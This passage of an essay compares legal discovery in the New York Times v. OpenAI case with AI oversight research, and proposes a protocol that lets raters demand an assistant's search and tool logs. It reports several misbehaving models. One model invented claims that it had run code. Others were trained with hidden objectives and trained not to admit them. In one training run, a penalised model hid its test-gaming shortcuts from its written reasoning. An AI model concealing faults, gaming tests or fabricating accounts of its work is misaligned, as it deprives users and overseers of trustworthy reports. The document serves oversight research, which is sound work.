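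In November Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce its in-house lawyers' communications about the deletion, which she considered likely to bear on whether any infringement was willful (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025)). She held that OpenAI had given up any privilege "by making a moving target of its privilege assertions", as quoted in Ars Technica's *OpenAI desperate to avoid explaining why it deleted pirated book datasets*. But she found that the authors suing OpenAI had not established the crime-fraud exception, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025).

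OpenAI objected to Wang's ruling. At a hearing in January 2026, Stein told the company that its changes of position were "not a good look" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026)). But the next month he reversed the ruling and held that OpenAI had not waived its privilege (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein reverses Magistrate Judge's ruling on OpenAI's attorney-client privilege* (2026)). The authors therefore can't use OpenAI's shifting explanations to obtain its lawyers' advice.

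### Chats that users had deleted

OpenAI normally kept ChatGPT conversations, but it erased those that users deleted or held in "Temporary Chat" mode. In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI keep everything. She refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could set the deleted chats aside or make them anonymous. OpenAI replied that users had asked for these deletions and that privacy laws around the world provided for them.

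The publishers asked again in May, this time with evidence that OpenAI was deleting a significant number of chats. OpenAI still would not say whether it would keep them without an order. On May 13, *Order* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI argued that the deleted chats would add nothing to the billions it still had. Wang's second *Order* (2025), three days later, responded by describing a hypothetical user who gets Times articles from ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If such people delete more often than others, a sample of the surviving chats will make copying look rarer than it was. Suppose users delete a third of all chats, and copied articles appear in ten of every million deleted chats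 but only one of every million kept ones. The true rate is four per million, but even a very large sample of kept chats would show a rate of one per million.

Stein upheld the order on June 26, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025)). The inference is reasonable, but people also delete chats about their health, their marriages and their jobs. OpenAI argued in its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people without evidence that this was necessary. OpenAI had told its users that they could delete their chats, whereas Google could have saved its employees' chats without breaking a promise to anyone outside the company.

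Users had some protection. OpenAI stored the chats separately, and Wang assured the company that they would not become public and that the order was "not forever" (Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025)). She also asked the parties for a way to test whether deleted chats differed from kept ones. That was probably the best way to limit the intrusion, since a small comparison could have shown whether OpenAI needed to keep everything. The parties later ran such a test, but the result is redacted in the public copy of the publishers' motion.

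OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving chats from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed, many of which sound like news sites. This narrower duty covers the accounts most likely to hold evidence and lets everyone else's deletions take effect.

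### How the parties arrived at 20 million

The publishers first asked in May 2024 for logs "related to" their articles. OpenAI answered that it could not search for them because it compresses old conversations and leaves only a few details, such as the date, searchable. Finding every chat that mentioned the Times would mean decompressing billions of others. Both sides therefore accepted a sample but disagreed about its size.

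The table uses the publishers' estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant. OpenAI (2025) cites that estimate, and the proposals, in its objection to handing over the sample. The last column is the 95% margin of error on the number of relevant chats if the true share is 0.001%.

| Sample size | Who proposed it | Relevant conversations expected | Margin of error |
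|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | Publishers, May 2025 | 14,000 to 84,000 | ±2% |
| 120 million | Publishers, in a later motion | 1,200 to 7,200 | ±6% |
| 20 million | OpenAI, June 2025 | 200 to 1,200 | ±14% |

The publishers accepted a sample of 20 million conversations, enough to estimate how often ChatGPT repeated their articles. Larger samples would have given a more precise estimate, which a jury would hardly have needed, but also more individual examples of copying. In August the publishers picked the conversations from a list of dates and similar details, so OpenAI could not select favorable ones. OpenAI then decompressed the conversations and removed information that could identify users.

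### Who should search the sample

In October 2025 the publishers demanded all 20 million conversations. OpenAI said it had never agreed to that and offered to search the sample itself and hand over the relevant chats. In its view, the publishers were asking for about 20 million private conversations to find at most 1,200 useful ones. It warned that removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of 650,000 unnamed users, and two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI also cited *Nichols v. Noom*, in which another judge in the same court had ordered a keyword search before a weight-loss company produced its users' chats.

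The publishers called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" in a letter to Wang (News Plaintiffs (2025)). They also objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' thinking.

In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein affirmed her order on January 5, 2026. The main reason was Wang's view, quoted in Belanger's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (2026), that logs without any copied articles "may still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense". If OpenAI argues that copying is rare, or that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things, the publishers need the other conversations to check that claim, and a search for their articles would leave those conversations out.

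The judges relied on three privacy safeguards: cutting the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting by court order what the parties may do with the evidence (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). OpenAI had compared the chats to wiretapped calls in an insider-trading case, where an appeals court had blocked the release of irrelevant conversations. Stein thought the privacy interest was weaker here because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome kind of discovery.

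The ruling's weakest argument is that users disclosed their chats voluntarily. Someone who asks ChatGPT about their immigration status has agreed to let OpenAI process the question, but is unlikely to expect a newspaper's lawyers to read it. The safeguards are more convincing, especially with another that OpenAI described, under which the publishers can search the chats but can't copy or print any that aren't directly relevant. Letting OpenAI run the searches, as it offered to do, would have protected users better, but it would also have let the company decide what was relevant, as Fisons did with its warning letter. Neither side proposed having a neutral expert run the searches for both. That would have kept most of the chats from the publishers without letting OpenAI choose the search terms.

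### Redactions and a second collection

OpenAI produced the sample on December 15, 2025, after an AI tool had blacked out more than 19 billion pieces of text, or about 950 per conversation. According to the publishers' motion, Wang called the result "unusable" at a hearing. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22. By the publishers' later account, fact discovery ended about a month after that. Some of the remaining redactions hid the publishers' names and web addresses, which their experts needed for searching. Automatic redaction can protect users while damaging the evidence, and the party holding the records controls how much the tool removes.

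The publishers had learned of Project Giraffe, an internal OpenAI effort to stop its models from repeating copyrighted text. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against such copying (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). The publishers say that OpenAI had collected 78 million of these logs and removed personal details from them by June 2023. Two years later, OpenAI told Wang that it had no way to search a large set of logs for particular content.

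Much of this came out through testimony. OpenAI's chosen witness, the engineer Vincent Monaco, was so badly prepared for his first deposition that Wang ordered him to answer questions for another three and a half hours, according to a news report that Currier quotes. The publishers say that at the second session, in April 2026, he admitted that OpenAI could search the logs. The following month, OpenAI told them that the 78 million conversations had been on the training-data inspection machine since April 2025. If so, the publishers had access to the evidence for a year without knowing what it was, while OpenAI was opposing its production. A right to inspect a vast collection is therefore much more useful if the inspecting party also has a right to ask what is in it.

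In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search its logs and of deleting billions of chats, some of them after the May 2025 order. They want the judge to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying, and to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million chats in its defense. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and looking for an "end run around proving their case" (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026)). The publishers' accusations are only one side's account, and the public version of their motion blacks out much of Monaco's testimony. OpenAI's statements may have been narrowly true, since being able to search 78 million prepared logs doesn't mean being able to search tens of billions of compressed ones. But an opponent who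 is told that no search is possible won't think to ask for a smaller collection that has already been searched.

The fight over the sample matters because OpenAI now relies on the sample in its defense. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use and related claims without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. In an October brief, OpenAI reported that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 per million chats. At that rate, ten billion chats would contain about 12,000 verbatim outputs, so copying could be very rare and still have happened thousands of times.

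The publishers argue that the sample is skewed. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chats the publishers had picked because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 after a processing error. Together, these replacements make up nearly a tenth of the sample. If the missing chats contained verbatim passages at ten times the average rate, they would have added about 20 examples, almost doubling the count. The sample also can't include chats that users deleted before the publishers made their selection, which were the chats Wang had worried about from the start.

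## Experiments that let a judge or auditor inspect an AI system's evidence

Researchers have tested whether access to evidence helps people or weaker AI models judge an AI system's claims, in settings much smaller than the dispute over ChatGPT's logs. Access usually helps, and judges who can read all the evidence do best. But none of the experiments below gave the judge a right to demand a particular record that the system had reason to withhold.

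Argument alone is a poor guide to which answer is true. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people discussed questions with language models that argued for either a true or a false answer. People who began with low confidence found arguments for true and false answers equally persuasive. Those who began confident in the true answer were harder to mislead. However, participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

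### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate using people in place of AI systems, most of them from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge could not read the story, but saw a question about it and two possible answers. Each debater defended one answer and could show the judge short passages, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert, called a consultant, whom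 the researchers assigned the wrong answer half the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with language models as the debaters and consultants. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked whether it matched. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Judges | No help | One consultant | Two debaters | Whole story |
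|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with human experts (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| People, with AI experts (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| Language model, with AI experts (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Having an opponent clearly helped. But both debaters had read the whole story, as if discovery in a lawsuit had worked perfectly. The bakery's lawyer could argue as well as anyone and still lose because he had never seen the engineer's email. These experiments therefore show what an opponent can do with full access to the evidence, but little about what it can do when it has to ask for that evidence.

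The consultant's half of the experiment is closer to the bakery's position. The judge could ask unlimited questions, but the consultant chose which passages to show. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong decisions, about 13 out of 25, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes worked, but the researchers expected it to get harder with more evidence and more skillful experts.

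Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several AI-written arguments and found that this made judges more accurate when two debaters argued, but less accurate when they heard only a consultant. Judges did worse with the consultant because persuasion helped wrong answers more than right ones. Most AI assistants, like the consultant, answer without an opponent.

Language-model judges did worst when the experts could only argue, better when they could also quote verified passages from the text, and best when they could only quote. An expert defending a wrong answer can invent a plausible story but can only quote what the text contains. Khan and colleagues warned that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence.

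### Letting the judge read everything

If quotations help a judge, the whole document should help more. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine kinds of question, with four language models as judges. Three kinds came with an article that the debaters could read but the judge could not see during debates. On these, every judge did best when the researchers simply gave it the article, including the weakest model, which got no benefit from watching a debate.

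This is the most direct evidence that a rater, meaning a person or model that scores an assistant's answers, should see the sources instead of a summary of them. But the articles were short enough to read. A rater could read the five pages behind an answer about oven safety but not 20 million chats, so someone would have to choose which chats the rater sees.

In the other six kinds of question, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, nothing was hidden from the judge, who differed from the debaters only in ability. Debate then gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The large gains in all three studies therefore depend on the researchers hiding a text from the judge. This is less of a weakness for discovery than for debate in general, because discovery is meant to address hidden texts. But it also means that access to records may not help a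 rater who can read the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how an assistant works. When the AI had an article to read, it chose the right answer 88% of the time. A judge who heard only a consultant tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at noticing wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Raters face the same trade-off, since they have a reason to stop checking a system that is usually right.

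Together, these studies tested setups where the party holding the evidence chooses what to show, where an opponent can read all of it, and where the judge can read all of it. None tested a judge who hasn't seen any of the evidence but can describe what they want and require the holder to produce it. Researchers could test this with the same stories and consultants. The judge would ask for every passage about a certain character, and the consultant would have to hand them over. Comparing the results with ordinary consultancy, where the judge can only ask questions, would show how much the judge gains from being able to compel production.

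### Cross-examination and newer debates

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had already tried to strengthen the questioning in 2020, in debates between people about counterintuitive physics problems. Dishonest debaters kept their claims vague and changed what they meant when challenged. To counter this, the researchers added cross-examination, which let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy wouldn't know how the argument had developed since, so it couldn't adjust its answer to fit. A deposition has some of the same effect, because it commits a witness to an account before the witness knows what other evidence will emerge.

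According to Michael and colleagues, Barnes and Christiano found that even with cross-examination, a dishonest debater could make an argument with so many steps that neither side could identify the mistake, though both knew the conclusion was wrong. Michael and colleagues saw little of this in their own debates, perhaps because such arguments are harder to make about a short story with verified quotations. A large production of documents could cause similar trouble if a rater has to find one bad step among hundreds of searches and tool outputs.

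Recent work has moved away from hidden stories, with mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% in one comparison, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. That drop could be chance, but it suggests that a debate can mislead a judge who would have done better alone.

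*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used debate to produce the scores that train a model. Earlier studies had mostly used it to help a judge answer questions. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer, and a critic supplied objections. The paper cites 2025 work by Engels and colleagues, who compared four oversight games and found that debate did best for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system. In all four games, though, oversight succeeded less often as the system grew stronger. If that pattern holds, judges will need more help from evidence as models improve.

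### Asking a model to report its own faults

An easier approach is to have the model point out its own mistakes. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries, including their own. The criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. But the models' ability to tell good answers from bad ones suggested that they had relevant knowledge they couldn't or didn't put into their criticisms. There was no sign of a motive for the omission, so it resembles an incomplete search more than Fisons's decision to withhold a letter.

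OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more direct version: training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. The model confesses after it answers, and the training rewards the confession separately for honesty, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the answer's score. This removes much of the reason to hide the fault. A court can't easily do the same, because an adverse document matters to the case by counting against the party that discloses it.

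*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of hallucination, which means making false or unsupported statements.

| | Model confessed | Model did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer did not | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, far more than the disclosure models would predict for a party with something to lose. It also confessed in about a fifth of the cases where it had done nothing wrong, so a confession is a reason to check the records but doesn't prove a fault. And a model can't confess to a mistake it doesn't recognize. The researchers could identify the missing 2.9% only because they knew independently which answers were wrong. Nobody made that check in the American disclosure pilot.

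### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

A 2025 auditing game by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and other organizations is the closest experiment to a production right, a rater's power to demand an AI system's records. They gave a language model a hidden objective by training it on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training, and then training it to exploit some of those flaws. The model came to do whatever it had learned the graders would score highly, including things the second stage had never rewarded.

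Four teams who did not know about the model's hidden objective tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. All three found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

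The game fits the legal comparison well, because the successful teams could inspect material that the model would not have revealed on its own. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The training data also included documents that described the flaws, much like the engineer's email. A real model could pick up a bad habit from thousands of examples even if no document described it. The researchers also gave the teams their access at the start, so the game didn't test whether an auditor could work out what to ask for, or what a developer would do if it wanted to withhold something.

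Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger, automated version in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring a country, and then trained the models not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
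|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that has the model continue plain text, with a second AI writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Several tools that expose the model's internal activity helped with the easier models, but none did as well overall as the best prompting methods. More access could also reduce success. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes hardly used a tool, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or saw the right clue but didn't draw the right conclusion. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is fairly weak by late 2026 standards, so a better one might use the same access more effectively.

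These results don't contradict those of the 2025 game, because none of the *AuditBench* tools gave access to the training data. Access to internal activity is more like having a party's brain scan than its correspondence. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions, but much less often on models that had learned it from example conversations. This difference supports the suspicion that the hidden objective in the 2025 game was unusually easy to find.

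### Comparing an assistant's account with its logs

For everyday answers, the most useful records are usually much simpler. In April 2025 the research organization Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, with no way to run code, on tasks such as finding a large prime number. The model's answers often described running code. When the testers questioned these accounts, the model tended to defend them with more invented details, including a laptop on which the code had supposedly run.

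Questioning the model was thus a poor substitute for reading the log, which would have shown in seconds that no code had run. The case was unusually clear because the tool didn't exist, so every claim to have used it had to be false. When a model does run code but misreports the result, an auditor has to read the log more closely.

Assistants that search the web raise a similar problem. Many of them are really several AI agents working together. Some search and summarize pages, others write notes, and a main agent, the orchestrator, assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checked three such systems by comparing sampled sentences from each agent with the material that the agent had actually received. For each sentence they asked whether:

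- anything the agent received supported it
- that support came with a citation
- the agent had passed on the citations needed to back up the sentence

Agents that summarized one page at a time made few mistakes, but most others made many. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, for example, the agents that wrote research notes made a mistake in 71% of the sampled sentences, and the orchestrator in 31%. Of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports, 85% began with the orchestrator, but only about 31% of those were hallucinations. In the rest, the orchestrator had material that supported the sentence but relied on an uncited passage or lost some of the citations.

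If the linked page doesn't support a sentence, the assistant may have invented the claim or taken it from another page and cited the wrong one. Inventing a claim is much worse, but a rater can't tell which happened without the log. The checking was automated and agreed with human reviewers on 76% of a sample of sentences, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Hirsch and colleagues also used what they had learned to make two small changes, one of which was to give the orchestrator original excerpts instead of another agent's notes. The changes led to an increase of about 5% in the share of claims that the citations supported.

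### Citations that work and pages that go missing

Checking citations is a limited form of inspection that requires no special access. Estimates of how often a cited page supports the claim vary widely, partly because the tests use different questions and definitions. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the rate ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research tool to 94% for Claude with search. In a harder test based on real users' requests, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested public research tools in August 2025 and found citation accuracy between about 31% and 79%.

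*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) explains why readers may trust citations too much. All 14 models it tested usually gave working links to relevant pages, but those pages were much less reliable in supporting the models' claims. When the models searched more, this problem got worse, though the links looked as good as before. Checking only that a link opens and is on topic is therefore a poor test of accuracy. Verified quotations, like those in the debate experiments, would make checking easier by showing the rater the supporting passage.

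None of these tests would catch an omission. Suppose a buyer asks an assistant whether an oven is safe. The assistant retrieves four favorable reviews and a repair technician's report that the gas valve sticks, then writes a reassuring answer that cites the reviews accurately but leaves out the report.

The nearest available measure comes from *DeepTRACE*, which found that between 55% and 95% of research tools' answers to contested questions were one-sided. But an answer can be one-sided because the assistant never found the other side, because it found it and left it out, or because one side really is much stronger. Only comparing the answers with the retrieved pages could distinguish these causes. Hirsch and colleagues collected everything each agent received, so they could have made this comparison, but they checked only the sentences the agents wrote. Checking whether contrary evidence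 in the retrieved pages also appears in the answers would show how often assistants leave it out. Such a study looks fairly cheap to run, and it would measure the failure that discovery was designed to correct.

### When a penalty changes what a model writes

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in the answer. But such a record can easily lose its value. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

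Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's safety report. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

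This was a small run and not part of any released model. But in a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* summarizes earlier OpenAI research that found the same result. Under enough pressure, models learned to keep their intent out of their written reasoning and went on cheating. Google's employees reacted to legal risk in much the same way when they moved sensitive conversations to chats that left no record.

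The danger is greatest for records the model writes itself. Ordinary software logs which pages the model opened and which code it ran, so training can't teach the model to leave out those entries. But a penalty could still encourage the kind of deliberate ignorance that the English rules allow.

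## A right to demand records for people who rate AI answers

Fairly ordinary software could give the people who rate an AI assistant's answers something close to discovery. Some companies already let customers see which pages an assistant consulted, and researchers have proposed fuller records. But raters still have no power to demand a record that the operator (the company running the assistant) would rather not show. A protocol that gave them this power would cost little per answer, but it couldn't reveal what the assistant would have found in a search it never ran.

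### What already exists

OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, describes a "sources" field that lists every web address the model consulted, often more than it cites. The record also shows whether the model searched or opened a page. It usually includes the search queries, but a developer who posted *Responses API* on the company's forum found none in five of ten search calls. According to OpenAI's *websocket events*, developers can also request search results and the output of code the model ran, but they get its reasoning only in encrypted form.

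Operators' logs may be incomplete. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined about 14,000 answers from that year's search models. OpenAI's GPT-4o models seemed to cite nearly everything they read, but 7% of their citations were missing from their logs. Strauss, Yang and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trimmed the logs, and proposed that every provider attach an identifier and a relevance score to each retrieved page so that outsiders could compare the pages a model read with those it cited. They mainly wanted publishers to get credit and payment, but raters could use the same record.

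Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that a list of actions isn't enough, because it doesn't link each claim to the passage that supports it. Their proposed standard also measures whether an answer reveals contradictions in the evidence and how much effort an audit takes. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, built a "skeptic agent" that reads every document a report cites and looks for evidence against its claims. It doesn't read pages the assistant retrieved but didn't cite.

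The protocol proposed below combines these ideas with three devices from civil procedure: requests that the operator must answer, a log of withheld records, and a rule for scoring missing records. The combination is new, and nobody seems to have tested it.

### What a rater could demand

| Record | What it could show | Likely reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Whether the assistant looked for evidence against its answer | They may repeat a user's private details |
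| Pages a search returned | What the assistant could have opened | The search provider's license |
| Pages opened but not cited | Contrary evidence that the answer left out | The publisher's license |
| Tool outputs | Whether code ran and what it produced | Private files or passwords |
| Drafts | Whether a caveat disappeared before the final version | They may reveal confidential reasoning |
| Operator's instructions | Whether the operator told the assistant to favor a product | Trade secrets |

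The log has to separate the pages a search returned from the pages the assistant opened, because assistants often cite pages they haven't opened. Singha Roy and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. The log should keep both the exact text the assistant received and a copy of the full page, so that a rater can tell whether an assistant left out a warning it had read or saw only a reassuring snippet from higher up the page.

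### The protocol

1. A gateway between the assistant and its tools records every query, page and tool output. The assistant can't edit or delete these records.
2. The gateway automatically indexes everything the assistant retrieved and marks which pages it opened and cited. The rater receives the index with the answer.
3. The rater, or an opposing model whose job is to find fault with the answer, requests records by number or description, such as "every page reporting that the drug didn't work". The gateway finds the matches, so the operator can't choose a narrow reading of the request.
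4. If the operator withholds something, it lists the item in a log with its type, length, date and a specific reason, such as privacy, licensing or confidential instructions.
5. A neutral checker reads every withheld item that the rater challenges and a random sample of the others.
6. The rater scores the answer against the records and applies a fixed rule to any that are missing.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype of the first step. The recorder gives each event a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the event, and copies it into the next event's record, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. It also publishes a hash of each batch on a public blockchain, so the operator can't later substitute a different log. In tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and substitution. It added about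 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events cost an estimated $2.30.

These safeguards protect only what the recorder has captured. If the assistant can reach the web by another route, the log will look complete when it isn't. The gateway must be the only route, and someone other than the operator should test that it is.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models quote evidence for or against a claim, and an auditor judges each quotation without being shown which side the first model had assigned it to. Similarly, the checker could classify a withheld page before seeing the operator's reason for withholding it. In the paper's tests, the outcome depended mostly on which model did the auditing, so the choice of checker matters a lot. The verdicts that passed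 the audit were right only 77% to 81% of the time, so a person should decide appeals.

Under the rule for missing records, the rater assumes that a page contradicts the answer if the index lists it but the operator can't produce it, or if the checker rejects the reason for withholding it. In a published evaluation, this assumption lowers the operator's score. In training, the operator should discard the answer instead, because a low score would penalize the assistant for a record it didn't lose. If the reason for withholding a page is valid, the checker tells the rater only whether the page supports or contradicts the answer.

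### Forty pages about a drug

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a drug prevents migraines. The assistant retrieves 40 pages and cites six, all of which say that it does. Five of the other 34 describe trials in which the drug did no better than a placebo. A rater who checks only the citations will find nothing wrong.

With the index, the rater can open some of the uncited pages. If the rater opens five at random, the chance of missing all the contrary ones is

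(29/34) × (28/33) × (27/32) × (26/31) × (25/30) ≈ 0.43

So a rater who opens five random pages finds at least one contrary page about 57% of the time. Opening ten raises this to about 85%, and fifteen to 96%. If only one of the 34 pages is contrary, a rater who opens five finds it 15% of the time.

An opposing model can read all 34 documents for about $1.50, at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This is based on figures from Singha Roy and colleagues, which imply about 15,000 tokens per document, or 510,000 in total. Even if the model recognizes each contrary page only half the time, it finds at least one 97% of the time, provided its misses are independent. The table assumes that a rater earns $60 an hour and takes five minutes per page, and that the model flags five pages.

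| Method | Chance of finding a contrary page | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rater opens 5 pages at random | 57% | $25 |
| Rater opens 10 pages at random | 85% | $50 |
| Rater opens all 34 pages | 100% | $170 |
| Opposing model reads all 34 and rater opens the 5 it flags | 97% | about $27 |

The 97% is likely too high, since a model that doesn't recognize one description of a failed trial may miss the other four for the same reason.

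The penalty needed to discourage an omission again depends on the chance of detection. Suppose that leaving out the contrary pages gains an answer two points out of ten when the rater doesn't notice. If the rater notices with probability q, training will favor the omission unless the penalty is larger than 2 × (1−q)/q. When the rater opens five random pages, the penalty has to be about 1.5 points. If only one page is contrary, the same check requires a penalty of 11.6 points, which is more than the whole scale. At the opposing model's 97% detection rate, less than a tenth of a point is enough.

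Finding the five pages doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. The failed trials may have been small or badly run, so the assistant may have been right to give them little weight. It would still be at fault for leaving them out if a careful reader would want to know about them.

### Searches the assistant never ran

The protocol's biggest gap is that an assistant can avoid contrary pages by not looking for them, much as the English duty covers only documents a party knows about. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a research agent the same documents in two orders, with either supporting or opposing evidence first. Both runs in each pair began with the same query, but by the fourth round the queries differed in 64% of pairs. *DRNoise* (2026) found that agents don't consistently retrieve the underlying records when a page offers an attractive direct answer.

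Xiao and colleagues also developed a statistical correction that predicts what each document in the collection supports, then adjusts the result using the documents the agent opened, giving more weight to those it was unlikely to pick. Compared with averaging the documents read, the correction cut the error by 60% for that agent but by only 9% on a set of medical questions. It requires a fixed collection and a known chance of picking each document, which the open web doesn't provide.

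A more practical remedy is to give the opposing model its own search budget. If the log contains no query about failed migraine trials, the opponent can run one. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes evaluators that gather their own evidence because the answer alone may not contain what they need. This goes beyond discovery, since the opponent investigates the drug as well as the assistant's files. The rater should separately record whether the assistant failed to look for evidence or found it and left it out. The opponent's searches still won't uncover unpublished trials. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that an AI system can build a convincing case from positive studies when the null results are missing or hard to find.

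### Too many records and unreliable opponents

Forty pages are manageable, but a long research task could produce thousands. The opposing model can reduce the reading by passing on short extracts. Singha Roy and colleagues had two assistants revise their reports using either the full cited documents or the evidence that the skeptic agent and a supporting agent had extracted. The extracts were a tenth to a fifth as long as the full documents, and they improved the reports' quality scores by 4.4 and 12.0 points, compared with 4.1 and 9.7 for the full documents.

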